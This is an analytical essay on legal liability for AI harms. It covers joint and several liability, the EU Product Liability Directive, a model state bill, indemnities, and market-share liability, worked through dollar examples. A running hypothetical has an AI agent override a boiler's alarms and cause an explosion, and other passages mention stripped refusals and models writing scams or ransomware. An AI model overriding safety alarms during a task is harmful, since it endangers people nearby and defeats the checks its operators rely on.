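The chart by Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer lists seven states under full joint and several liability, 29 under a modified version and 14 under several liability. These labels are fairly loose. The chart lists Colorado as "modified", although a defendant there normally owes only its own share. It lists Connecticut as purely several, but Nguyen and colleagues cite a statute there that reallocates uncollectible shares.

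Comparing the same boiler case across states is more informative. The table assumes that the neighbour sues for negligence and that the jury's percentages stay the same. The South Dakota rule comes from *Joint and Several Liability*, a list of state reforms by the American Tort Reform Association, a business lobby. The other rules come from the law firm's chart.

| State | Rule for a defendant 20% at fault | Most the developer owes the neighbour | Most the neighbour can collect in total |
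|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Owes everything, usually without contribution | $10 million | $10 million |
| California | Owes all economic losses, but only its share of pain and suffering | $10 million | $10 million |
| South Dakota | Owes at most twice its share, because it is below 50% | $4 million | $9.5 million |
| Illinois | Owes its share plus all medical costs, because it is below 25% | $2 million | $10 million |
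| Iowa | Owes its share, because it is below 50% | $2 million | $5 million |
| Florida | Owes its share | $2 million | $5 million |

In Illinois, the neighbour can recover everything only because the deployer's share is exactly 25 per cent. If the jury had moved a single point from the deployer to the user, the neighbour would have collected $4.9 million. (Illinois also reallocates uncollectible shares when defendants settle up among themselves, so some of the shortfall might still reach the developer.)

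When a criminal misuses an AI model, the developer's share of fault tends to be small, so a 50 per cent threshold removes the developer's joint and several liability just when the criminal is unlikely to be able to pay. A 2005 West Virginia law, since replaced, dealt with this problem better. As the American Tort Reform Association summarises it, defendants who were at most 30 per cent at fault initially paid only their own shares. If the victim was still short after six months, those who were at least 10 per cent at fault could have to cover the rest. In the boiler case, that would bring the developer's bill back to about $4.22 million.

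The legal basis of the claim can matter as much as the state. Connecticut applies several liability to negligence claims and joint and several liability to other claims. A victim there with a product liability claim against the developer might recover in full, while one who could prove only negligence would depend on reallocation. English law keeps joint and several liability for indivisible injuries, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the court divide the loss among those responsible as it thinks just.

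### Why so many states cut the rule back

Los Angeles once had to pay an entire judgment although it was only 22 per cent responsible, because the driver who shared the blame could not pay. According to *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, results like this led Californians to pass Proposition 51 in 1986, which limited joint and several liability to economic losses.

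The wider move away from joint and several liability followed the spread of comparative fault, according to Best Lawyers, a legal directory. Before juries assigned percentages of fault, a defendant was either liable or not. Once a jury could find a defendant 22 per cent at fault, making that defendant pay all the damages looked like a mistake. Tennessee's highest court drew that conclusion itself and ended the rule in *McIntyre v. Balentine* (1992).

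Businesses also campaigned against joint and several liability. In 2011 the American Tort Reform Association told Pennsylvania legislators that the state's full version of the rule was an "outlier" and that cutting it back would attract employers. Pennsylvania now applies the rule only to defendants who bear at least 60 per cent of the fault, with some exceptions.

Most of these arguments concern fairness to defendants or a state's economy and have little to do with deterrence. Some legislatures generally abandoned the rule but kept it for dangers that spread widely and are hard to trace. Nevada retains it for spills of toxic substances, and Oregon for hazardous waste and pollution. Nguyen and colleagues cite these exceptions to support a similar one for generative AI.

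### How the rule changes what a developer does

Suppose the boiler accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year and a safeguard in the model would halve that chance. The safeguard spares society an expected $500,000 a year. If the developer is liable however careful it was, the safeguard is worth $100,000 a year to it under several liability, about $211,000 with reallocation and $350,000 if it always pays first. None of the rules gives it the full $500,000, but joint and several liability comes closest. (Under negligence, a developer that convinces the court it was careful owes nothing under any of them.)

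Joint and several liability also gives the developer a stake in its customers' finances. If the user had carried $4 million of insurance, the developer's final bill as first payer would have fallen from $7 million to $3 million. So the developer has a reason to ask industrial customers for proof of insurance, charge more if they have none, and stop them from connecting agents to dangerous equipment. If it runs the model on its own servers, it also has a reason to monitor how customers use it. Under several liability, the developer owes $2 million whether the user is insured or not.

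None of the three rules makes the user pay, so none gives the user a direct reason to be careful. Pressure has to come from the developer, the deployer or an insurer that inspects the AI system before selling a policy. A developer that sells only to deployers may not know who the users are, and would have to require the deployers to screen them.

This argument assumes a developer with plenty of money. In *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990), Kornhauser and Revesz find that neither rule is always better when some parties cannot pay. They reuse their landfill model, under strict liability, but now Row owns nothing. Row dumps as much waste as it likes because it will never pay for the damage. If Column is rich, joint and several liability makes it pay for all the damage, so it dumps less to allow for Row's excess. Under several liability, Column pays only in proportion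 to its own waste and dumps more.

If Column has only moderate assets, the bill for both firms' waste may exceed everything it owns. It would then lose everything whether or not it held back, so it dumps freely as well. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. Several liability leaves Column with a smaller bill that it can still reduce by being careful, so this rule prevents more harm over a range of asset levels.

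The same thing can happen with an AI safeguard. Suppose that an accident is certain, the developer is 20 per cent at fault, and nobody else can pay. For $0.5 million, the developer can add an automatic shutdown that cuts the loss from $10 million to $6 million. If the developer can pay all it owes, the shutdown reduces its liability from $2 million to $1.2 million under several liability, or from $10 million to $6 million under joint and several liability.

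| Developer's assets | Adds the shutdown under several liability? | Adds it under joint and several liability? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | No |
| $5 million | Yes | No |
| $50 million | Yes | Yes |

Several liability works better for developers with between $1.7 million and $6.5 million, but joint and several liability works better for rich developers when the safeguard is expensive. For example, if the shutdown cost $2 million, the developer with $50 million would add it only under joint and several liability.

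The leading developers own far more than $6.5 million, so for an accident of this size the domino effect mainly concerns small fine-tuners and deployers. In this example, the effect also depends on the safeguard making the accident smaller. If a safeguard prevents the accident, the developer keeps everything it owns, and a larger potential bill never makes prevention less attractive. Kornhauser and Revesz also note a model by Watts in which the effect disappears because one firm's chance of insolvency does not depend on the other's.

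### Small shares, small firms and open models

The usual complaint about joint and several liability is that a firm that is 1 per cent at fault can have to pay all the damages. One reply is that the percentages compare the parties' conduct, and that each party in the boiler case caused the whole loss. If the developer does not cover the user's share, the neighbour, which did nothing wrong, has to. This reply is persuasive when the developer clearly failed to take care, but less so when its liability is in doubt.

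Kornhauser and Revesz show why with an example of two solvent firms that are 25 and 75 per cent at fault for a $100 loss. The victim has an independent 50 per cent chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the firms expect to pay $12.50 and $37.50. Under joint and several liability, a victim who wins against only one firm collects the full $100 from it. This raises the expected payments to $31.25 and $43.75, so the firm less at fault expects to pay more than two thirds as much as the other, up from one third.

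Whether this is unfair depends on why the victim has only an even chance of winning. If both firms are liable but the evidence is hard to get, as it often will be with AI, the higher payments are closer to the harm they caused. If the firms may well have done nothing wrong, the rule makes them pay too much. The problem disappears when the same evidence decides both claims, since the victim then wins against both firms or neither. In an AI case, one log might be enough to establish what the agent did, but the developer's testing and the deployer's supervision would still be separate questions.

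The rule may also favour large companies, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could slow innovation by smaller firms. The direct burden falls mainly on large developers, because victims have little to gain from suing a firm with no money. But those developers will protect themselves by requiring start-ups that use their models to carry insurance, and a start-up that cannot afford it may lose access to the best models. This is arguably how the rule should work for a start-up that runs industrial boilers, but it would be wasteful for one that makes spelling games, even if a sensible developer would not require much cover in that case.

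The objection about open-weight models is harder to answer. A developer that publishes its weights cannot screen, monitor or charge the people who use them, but it could still owe the shares of anonymous fine-tuners and criminals. In the earlier ransomware example, a developer that owed 20 per cent of each loss would spend up to $4 million on hardening the model's refusals. Joint and several liability would raise that limit to $20 million, which helps only if the hardening costs between those two amounts. If no such precaution exists, the extra liability can only discourage release, even of a model that does more good than harm.

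A legislature could apply joint and several liability while the developer controls its model, and several liability once it publishes the weights. This would match the rule to the developer's ability to influence its customers. But it would also reward a company for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, so the most capable models would probably need an exception.

### The EU's rule

The EU adopted joint and several liability for defective products in 1985, and its revised Product Liability Directive extends it to software. The revised directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Under Article 12 of the text published by the Council of the European Union, businesses liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. Article 14 lets a business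 that has paid seek recourse from the others, in shares that national law determines.

Suppose the model was defective and the explosion had also injured a passer-by in an EU country, with damages of €1 million. The developer is liable as the maker of a defective component and the deployer as the maker of the finished product. The passer-by can collect the full €1 million from either. The developer has a defence if it proves that the finished product was defective because of the deployer's design.

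The factory operator is not one of the businesses that the Directive makes liable, so its carelessness counts as the act of a third party. Under Article 13, such an act does not reduce what the developer or deployer owes the victim. The same applies to a hacker who exploits a security flaw in the product. Under several liability, an American jury could assign the operator or the hacker a large share of the damages that the victim would never collect. The Directive therefore gives developers a stronger reason to guard against misuse, as long as the victim can show that the product was defective.

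Under an exception in Article 12, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek recourse from that company. This could protect a small fine-tuner from a claim by the deployer, but the victim can still sue the fine-tuner. The Directive has no matching provision for waivers that protect large developers. A lawyer could argue that the exception rules out such waivers, or that Article 14 leaves the matter to national law.

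Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and several will probably be late. The first country had done so by around the start of 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. By June, Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania were among those that had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Around mid-year, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

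States may not make the rules stricter or milder except where the Directive allows it. Even so, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that national drafts already differ on whether a firm can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. Developers would often want to use that defence.

The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves a client to bear the losses from an AI agent, according to *Agents IA* (2026) from the French trade site ActuIA. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are now divided over whether to bring AI liability rules back. Part of that debate is how hard it is to assign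 responsibility along the chain of AI firms, which Jahangir (2026) discusses with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### A model bill for American states

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* for state legislatures. The draft would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of harm from a defective frontier model would be jointly and severally liable for that harm, however small its share of fault.

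Defendants could then claim contribution from each other. The court would consider how far each caused the harm and contributed to the defect, what information each had about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. In the boiler case, the developer's share would be larger because it knew the model overrode alarms, but reduced because its actions were distant from the explosion.

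The bill has no rule for uncollectible shares. Unless a state's general law reallocates them, the developer would pay $7 million if the neighbour chose it and $2 million if the neighbour chose the deployer. A reallocation clause would be an easy improvement.

Its definition of "deployer" is also very broad, covering anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes. A person who carelessly followed a chatbot's advice and injured someone could be liable, along with the developer, for the entire loss. Victims would normally prefer to pursue the developer, but a user with a home and some savings to lose might still want a narrower definition.

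Under the bill, a developer avoids liability if it proves that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. A change does not count as substantial if the developer knew or should have known that releasing the model would make the change possible. By now any developer should know that people remove refusals from open-weight models, so the developer in the ransomware example would probably remain liable for the full $5 million if the court found the model defective.

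Developers might respond to this sort of liability by moving risky products into a subsidiary with few assets. The bill addresses this by treating a parent company as a developer if it has day-to-day managerial authority over the model's development or release. It exempts investors without that authority.

### Contracts that move the loss

A court's division of liability is final only if the parties have not agreed on a different one. An indemnity clause can require the deployer to repay whatever the developer has to pay a victim. A liability cap limits what the developer owes the deployer, and software suppliers often set it at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Neither clause binds the victim, but both can change who bears the loss in the end.

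Suppose the deployer has promised to indemnify the developer. The neighbour collects $10 million from the developer, which then recovers all of it from the deployer, and the deployer gets $0.5 million from the fine-tuner. The developer ends up bearing none of the loss, although the jury found it 20 per cent at fault. If the deployer has only $4 million, the developer recovers that plus the fine-tuner's $0.5 million and bears the remaining $5.5 million.

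Now suppose there is no indemnity, but the contract caps the developer's liability, including for contribution claims, at $200,000. If the neighbour collects from the deployer, the deployer can recover only $200,000 of the developer's $2 million share.

| Contract | Developer finally pays | Deployer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms, with reallocation | $4.22 million | $5.28 million |
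| Indemnity from a deployer that can pay in full | $0 | $9.5 million |
| Indemnity from a deployer with $4 million | $5.5 million | $4.0 million |
| Cap of $200,000, deployer sued first | $0.2 million | $9.3 million |

The contract matters even more in Alabama, which does not normally allow contribution between wrongdoers but does enforce a valid indemnity agreement. Without such an agreement, a developer that pays the whole loss there may be unable to recover any of it.

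The Future of Life Institute states in its bill that developers "routinely" use contracts to shift liability to firms that have little ability to test the model or make it safer, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible because any supplier would like such terms and small customers can seldom negotiate, though a large bank or hospital group may well get better ones. Indemnities sometimes also protect the customer. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. These promises put the risk on the firm that chose the training data or worked closely with the one that did.

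### Two bans on indemnity clauses

Colorado's 2026 Act and the model bill would both override some of these terms, but in different ways.

| | Colorado's Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Discrimination in important automated decisions | Harm from defective frontier models |
| Indemnities it voids | Those covering a developer's or a deployer's own discriminatory conduct | Any that protect a frontier developer |
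| Liability caps | Void if they have the effect of an indemnity | Void if they limit claims under the Act |
| Exception | Uses the developer did not intend, if it made the required disclosures | None |
| Insurance | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |

The Colorado ban protects both developers and deployers. The exception for unintended uses has less effect than it seems to, because the Colorado General Assembly already relieved developers of liability under the Act for such uses. An indemnity for those uses would mostly cover the developer's legal costs.

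The model bill protects only the firms further down the chain. A small fine-tuner that did not count as a frontier developer could still ask a deployer for an indemnity. The bill may stop a developer from claiming an indemnity against a deployer that broke a promise to keep the model away from live equipment. In that case, the developer could claim contribution for the deployer's share but could not shift the whole loss.

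Both laws are less clear about caps on liability. Colorado's Act covers a term that "has the effect" of an indemnity, so it might void a very low cap, but it otherwise leaves commercial contracts alone. The model bill voids terms that limit "claims arising under this Act", which probably include a deployer's claim for contribution, since the bill creates that right.

Neither law stops a developer from raising its prices to cover its expected liability. A developer that does so still benefits from making its model safer, whereas one fully indemnified by a solvent customer does not.

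### Can the firms be left to bargain?

Some economists would object to any such ban. If the developer and the deployer can negotiate, they should put the risk on whichever of them can reduce or bear it more cheaply, and a ban would hinder that.

Suppose the safeguard that halves a 10 per cent annual chance of the boiler accident costs the developer $300,000 a year. A solvent deployer that has given an indemnity expects to bear $9.5 million per accident, so the safeguard is worth $475,000 a year to the deployer, which should be willing to pay the developer the $300,000 to add it. Between two such firms, the indemnity does no harm, because the safeguard gets built with or without it.

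The bargain fails if the deployer cannot tell whether the developer has added the safeguard. The deployer will not pay extra for something it cannot check, and the developer, protected by the indemnity, has no reason of its own to add it. This is a serious problem for foundation models because developers usually know much more about their models' failures than their customers do. The developer may also spend too little because it negotiates with each deployer separately, as in Tsoy's model.

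A deployer with little money is less of a problem than it may seem, as long as liability is joint and several. If the deployer has only $1 million, the developer still bears $8.5 million after the indemnity. The safeguard is worth $425,000 a year to the developer, so the developer will add it without help. If the deployer has $5 million, the safeguard is worth $250,000 a year to the deployer and $225,000 to the developer, so they have to share its cost.

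Under several liability, even perfect bargaining would not get the safeguard built. The developer and the deployer together would owe only $4.5 million per accident, so the safeguard would be worth $225,000 a year to them. The rest of the benefit would go to the neighbour, who is not part of the negotiation. People who trust firms to bargain well therefore have a reason to support joint and several liability, because it makes the bargaining firms liable for most of the victim's loss.

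The main argument for banning indemnities is that deployers cannot see some of the risks they take on. A narrower law could void an indemnity only where the loss came from a flaw the developer knew about, or should have found, and did not disclose. Large customers could still take on risks they understood, and the developer would have a reason to tell them about the rest. It is difficult for courts to decide what the developer should have found, but they already have to do so in any negligence case against it.

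## Market-share liability: from the DES drug cases to AI models

Dividing a loss by fault works only if the victim knows whom to sue. Sometimes she knows what kind of product hurt her but cannot find out which company made it. Under the ordinary rule she recovers nothing, even if every company that could have made it was careless. Market-share liability is an exception that American courts devised in the 1980s for victims of one drug, DES, and some scholars now propose it for AI.

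### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

Market-share liability grew out of *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a case about a hunting accident. On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men, who both fired carelessly in his direction. Bird shot hit his right eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held each man liable for the whole loss unless he could prove that he had not caused it. Otherwise each could have blamed the other, and Summers would have had no remedy.

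Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women, mainly between 1947 and 1971, to try to prevent miscarriages. It caused cancer in some of their daughters, about ten years or more after exposure. By then the daughters could rarely find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock.

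Judith Sindell, who had developed a bladder tumour and precancerous growths, sued eleven of the companies. Five of them were before the Supreme Court of California in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), its leading decision on the subject. The companies argued that the hunting case did not apply because they knew no more than she did about who had made the pills. The court rejected that argument because the hunters had not known whose shot had caused the injury either. It gave more weight to the objection that the real culprit was quite likely absent, since only five of the 200 companies were before it, whereas the two hunters had been the only possible culprits.

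The court considered the companies' share of sales instead of how many companies there were. Sindell claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six others had sold 90 per cent of the DES on the market. If she could prove that and bring those companies to court, there would be only a 10 per cent chance that the company responsible was not among them.

The resulting rule applies only if the makers sold an identical product, the victim, through no fault of her own, cannot identify which of them made the one that hurt her, and the defendants together account for a "substantial" share of the market. Each defendant pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the product that hurt her. One company had already escaped liability this way by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

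The court did not define "substantial". It took much of the idea from a law student's article, which had suggested 75 to 80 per cent. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the Supreme Court of California held that a maker's 10 per cent share of national sales was not enough.

Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that a company might have to pay although it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's illness. The majority replied that, although this is true of any single case, the errors cancel out over many cases. Suppose 1,000 women each lose $1 million and a company sold 10 per cent of the pills. Its pills probably injured about 100 of them, a loss of $100 million. Under the court's rule, it pays $100,000 to each of the 1,000 women, which is also $100 million. The majority's reply is good when the pills are equally dangerous and most of the victims sue, but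 it doesn't much help a company facing one enormous claim.

### Who bears the missing shares

Suppose four makers, A, B, C and D, hold 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of sales. A victim loses $10 million and cannot tell whose product caused the loss. C is bankrupt and D is abroad, so only A and B are in court.

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that liability in such a case is several only. Under that rule, A pays $5 million and B pays $3 million, so the victim collects $8 million and bears the other $2 million. The plaintiffs in *Brown* had asked for joint and several liability or, alternatively, for the court to scale up the shares of the makers present.

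| Rule | A pays | B pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability (*Brown*) | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million |
| Shares scaled up to 100% (rejected in *Brown*) | $6.25 million | $3.75 million | $10 million |
| Washington's rule, if only B can prove its sales | $7 million | $3 million | $10 million |

The court refused because both alternatives would make a company pay for other companies' pills. The refusal is consistent with keeping joint and several liability for an accident like the boiler explosion, where each party's failing was necessary for the whole loss. In a DES case, one maker caused the entire loss and the others caused none of it, so there is less reason to make A cover C's share.

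Washington's highest court developed its rule in two other DES cases. The rule presumes that the defendants have equal shares that add up to 100 per cent. A company that proves a smaller share pays only that share, and the companies that cannot prove theirs cover the difference, unless someone can prove how much the absent makers sold. In the example, losing its sales records costs A $2 million. A rule like this gives AI companies a reason to keep usage data, although a company with an unusually large share might still prefer to lose the data.

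### Payment for risk instead of causation

Wisconsin and New York moved further from the hunting case. In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), Wisconsin's highest court thought market shares too hard to prove and told juries to divide the loss according to how much each company had contributed to the risk. The jury may consider a company's sales and whether it tested the drug, warned doctors or led the effort to get it approved. The victim needs to sue only one company, which can then bring in others. A company still avoids liability if it proves its pills could not have reached her mother.

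In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals called Wisconsin's method "the most refined approach" but would not ask juries to apply it in the hundreds of cases then pending in the state, so it based shares on the national market. California courts had spent years working with smaller markets before they also settled on national figures.

New York also made a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy pay its share even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother had taken another company's pill. The court reasoned that each company was paying for the danger it had created for the public at large, and that making a more recognisable pill was no reason to pay less. One judge dissented on this point and would have excused companies that could prove this, while holding the rest jointly and severally liable so that the women recovered their full damages.

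*Write This Down* (Page, 2019) contains a model statute that mostly follows New York law. An example in the paper shows the problem with measuring market share locally. Two drug companies sold DES through two pharmacies, and each company supplied 90 per cent of the DES at one pharmacy and 10 per cent at the other. One pharmacy kept good records, but the other burned down. The court knows that the first company supplied 90 per cent of the pills at the surviving pharmacy and, without evidence from the other, assumes it supplied 50 per cent there. If each pharmacy's customers bring equal claims, that company pays 70 per cent of the total, although it caused half the harm.

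| Version | What sets a company's share | Can it escape by proving innocence? | Who bears missing shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (*Sindell*, *Brown*) | Sales | Yes | Victim |
| Wisconsin (*Collins*) | Contribution to risk, as the jury sees it | Yes | Defendants |
| New York (*Hymowitz*) | National sales | No | Victim |
| Page's model statute | National sales | No | Victim |

The model statute lets a victim start by suing one defendant, as in Wisconsin, but she must state that she has tried to identify the maker. Page includes this requirement because a victim who learns that a bankrupt company made the product has a strong incentive to conceal it and sue solvent companies instead. She has three years to sue from when she discovered the injury or should have, however long ago the product was sold. She cannot claim punitive damages.

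### Why most courts refused, and two exceptions

Courts in several states declined to adopt market-share liability even for DES. Missouri's highest court thought it abandoned the causation requirement, Iowa's left the matter to the legislature, and Illinois's expected it to overburden the courts. Ohio and Georgia later banned it by statute.

Courts that accepted market-share liability for DES have mostly declined to extend it to other products, usually because the products were not alike or the victim could have known the brand. Page gives the examples of cigarettes, whose smokers generally know the brand; breast implants, which differ in design and warnings; and asbestos products, which contain different amounts of asbestos. In 1991, however, Hawaii applied the rule to a blood protein that had infected a patient with HIV, although the protein is harmful only if the donor carried the virus.

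Lead pigment is the best-known exception. Steven Thomas, born in 1990, suffered lead poisoning in Milwaukee houses dating from 1900 and 1905. In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), Wisconsin's highest court let him sue seven pigment companies or their successors under the *Collins* rule, although he had already received about $324,000 from his landlords' insurers. The trial judge had thought the case quite unlike DES because somebody could have applied the paint at any time in almost a century, and the companies controlled neither the finished paint nor its upkeep. The pigment, white lead carbonate, also came in three chemical forms, but a toxicologist testified for Thomas that the form did not affect how much lead a child's body absorbs.

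Wisconsin's legislature disliked the decision and in 2013 limited the rule to chemically and physically identical products. The victim must also sue within 25 years of the product's last sale, and must name companies that together made at least 80 per cent of the product in her market. Page points out that the time limit could have barred some DES daughters from suing.

Later pigment cases raised problems over which companies belonged in the pool of defendants. A federal appeals court overturned verdicts of $2 million for each plaintiff because the trial judge had let the jury hold companies liable as makers of finished paint, and not only as makers of the pigment, according to the Illinois State Bar Association. An AI case would similarly need to distinguish a model's developer from a company that builds an application on the model, since they make different products.

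The other exception is MTBE, a petrol additive that spreads easily through groundwater. Petrol from different refiners mixes in shared pipelines and storage tanks, so nobody could say whose MTBE had reached a particular well. In *New Hampshire v. Exxon Mobil* (2015), the state's highest court upheld a verdict of about $236 million against Exxon, 28.94 per cent of a loss of roughly $817 million. The case was easier than DES in one respect, because the pollution in a well could have come from several refiners at once.

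### What a safer product saves its maker

The California court expected its rule to encourage safer products. It does so only weakly if payment depends on sales alone.

Suppose the four makers sell 100 million units a year between them, and each unit causes an average of $1 of harm that nobody can trace. For simplicity, all four are solvent and in court, and every victim recovers. The total harm is $100 million, of which B's 30 million units cause $30 million. B can redesign its product to halve the danger, which would spare victims $15 million a year. The total harm would fall to $85 million, and B would pay 30 per cent of that, or $25.5 million, instead of $30 million. Because B would save only $4.5 million, it will not redesign the product if doing so costs $6 million.

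| Maker | Harm its product causes after B's redesign | Pays if shares follow sales | Pays if shares follow sales × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | $42.5 million | $50 million |
| B | $15 million | $25.5 million | $15 million |
| C | $15 million | $12.75 million | $15 million |
| D | $5 million | $4.25 million | $5 million |

B's competitors receive the other $10.5 million of the benefit. In general, if a firm with market share m sells q units and cuts the harm per unit by d, total harm falls by q × d, but the firm's own liability falls by only m × q × d. It therefore keeps a fraction m of the savings. A near-monopolist would have almost the full incentive to reduce harm, and D would have a twentieth of it. The rule also makes the safe firm subsidise the others, since B now pays $25.5 million for causing $15 million of harm.

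Weighting each firm's market share by its product's risk fixes this. If firm i sells qᵢ units with an expected harm of rᵢ each, its share becomes qᵢ × rᵢ divided by the total for all firms. B's share drops from 30 per cent to 15/85, or about 17.6 per cent, and its bill falls by the full $15 million. The payments still add up to exactly what the victims lost. Achieving both was impossible in the landfill and boiler examples, where several parties were each responsible for the same damage, but here each loss has a single cause.

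The weighted share is also the probability that B's product caused any given loss. Sales alone give the right probability only when all the products are equally dangerous, which is why courts insist on identical products. On this view, the Wisconsin court was right to disregard the chemistry of white lead if the toxicologist was right. A court could therefore also apply the rule to products of unequal danger if it could measure the danger.

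That measurement need not be perfect. Suppose the court detects only half of B's improvement and credits it with reducing risk by a quarter instead of a half. B's share is then 22.5/92.5, or 24.3 per cent, and it pays about $20.7 million. It saves $9.3 million, which is more than the $6 million the redesign costs. Wisconsin's jury factors are a rough version of this weighting, though a jury may give a company credit for conduct that did not make the product safer.

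### Lior's case for using the rule in AI

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and sell similar systems. Some injuries may also appear only years later, as with DES. Lior's examples include harms from AI-assisted gene editing and facial recognition. The prospect of paying for untraceable harms could also encourage companies to document and track their products. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the rule outside the DES cases.

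With only a handful of large AI developers, a victim could easily sue companies that together hold a substantial share of the market, and most of them could pay. But it is doubtful that their models are similar enough in the harm they can do. In the DES cases, the drug was dangerous whoever made it, so every company in court had sold the same harmful product. Two language models may have much the same architecture while one refuses to write a scam letter and the other writes it. A developer whose model would have refused has a good argument that it should not share liability.

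Lior also offers a moral reason: companies that learn from each other's products and follow the same safety standards share responsibility when a flawed product reaches the market. In *Sindell*, the Supreme Court of California rejected a similar argument, observing that imitation is common in industry and that liability on that basis could make one manufacturer pay for an entire industry's defects. The court also discussed an earlier case about blasting caps that had injured 13 children. The six makers had left some of their safety work to a trade association, and the judge in that case was willing to treat them as jointly controlling the risk. AI developers that set safety standards together might resemble those six companies more than 200 drug makers. It would be unfortunate if the prospect of shared liability discouraged them from cooperating on safety.

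Under negligence, the victim would have to show that each developer in the pool had been careless. This preserves developers' incentive to be careful, but the trial would be very long because the court would have to examine the safety work of five companies when only one of them had anything to do with the injury.

### When the developer is really unknown

In most AI accidents, the victim can find out whose model was involved. The factory in the boiler case has a contract and an invoice, and a person misled by a chatbot generally knows which chatbot it was. A company that runs its own model also has records of who used it. The maker is most likely to be unknown when a stranger sends the victim a model's output, such as a scam email, a cloned voice on the telephone or malicious software.

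Even here, the two main conditions, identical products and an unknown maker, are hard to satisfy together. Copies of an open-weight model are identical, but they all come from the same developer, so investigators who can tell which model wrote the ransomware know whom to sue and don't need market shares. When they can't tell, the candidates are probably models from different developers, with different safeguards, and so not identical.

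Market-share liability fits better one step down the chain, among the companies that host a model. Suppose ten companies rent out access to copies of the same open-weight model, and a scammer used one of them. None of the ten kept logs, so the victim cannot identify which one it was. All ten sold the same service, and each could have screened its customers. A court could divide the hosts' part of the loss in proportion to the amount of text each had generated. This would give hosts some reason to screen customers, though only the fraction m of the full incentive. The rules on altered models and criminal users would still govern the developer's liability.

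Models built from other models are an intermediate case. A fine-tuner may train a model on another model's answers or blend the weights of several models. A harmful output may then resemble those of several model families without anyone being able to tell which one contributed the dangerous ability. This is a little like petrol from different suppliers mixed in a shared pipeline, but a court would still need evidence that each source model was dangerous.

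### Tracing an output to its model

Logs are the best evidence of which company's model wrote a scam letter. A developer that keeps its users' conversations can search them for its text. The search fails if the company has deleted the records, as privacy promises often require, or if the scammer rewrote the letter. A victim also needs a court order to make a company search its logs, and a court may hesitate to order five companies to search the private conversations of millions of people.

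A watermark can work without logs. When a model writes, there are often several possible next words that would work about equally well. Watermarking software uses a secret key to mark some of the options at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to pick those. Anyone with the key can count the marked choices. If the key marks half the options, an unwatermarked text with 200 such choices will contain about 100 marked ones, and almost never 140. Google's SynthID works roughly like this for text.

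Text watermarking is weak on short messages and on answers with only one natural wording, and another model can remove the mark by paraphrasing. With open weights, the user controls the software that picks the words and can leave the watermark out. Pictures, video and sound can carry stronger marks, along with a signed record of the tool that made them, but a screenshot discards the record. A 2024 California law requires large providers to embed the company's name and the system's version in such files, but it does not cover text. So tracing works best for ordinary customers of large companies, and worst for a criminal who runs a copied model at home.

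Weaker clues can still be worth something. Suppose a malicious program contains a coding habit that appears in 5 per cent of B's output and 1 per cent of everyone else's. Starting from the market shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, the chance that B's model wrote the program rises from 30 to about 68 per cent. The victim could then perhaps sue B in the ordinary way, because B is more likely than not to be the source. (All of this assumes that an AI system wrote the program in the first place.)

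### Why proof of innocence matters more for AI

Page expects digital records to make untraceable products rarer. Whether developers help make their products traceable depends partly on whether they can escape liability by proving that their product did not cause the harm.

Maker B has halved the danger of its product and now causes $15 million of harm a year. Suppose it is an AI developer and can make all its output traceable.

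| | B's yearly bill |
|---|---|
| Output untraceable, shares follow sales | $25.5 million |
| Output traceable, B can prove innocence (California) | $15 million |
| Output traceable, B cannot escape (New York) | $36 million |

Under California's rule, B pays its own victims and drops out of every other case, so being traceable saves it $10.5 million. Under New York's rule, B pays its own victims the full $15 million plus 30 per cent of the $70 million in harm caused by the other three companies, so being traceable costs it $10.5 million. This penalty did little damage in the DES cases because the drug had been off the market for 18 years and could no longer be redesigned. For a technology still on sale, New York's rule would penalise developers that label their output.

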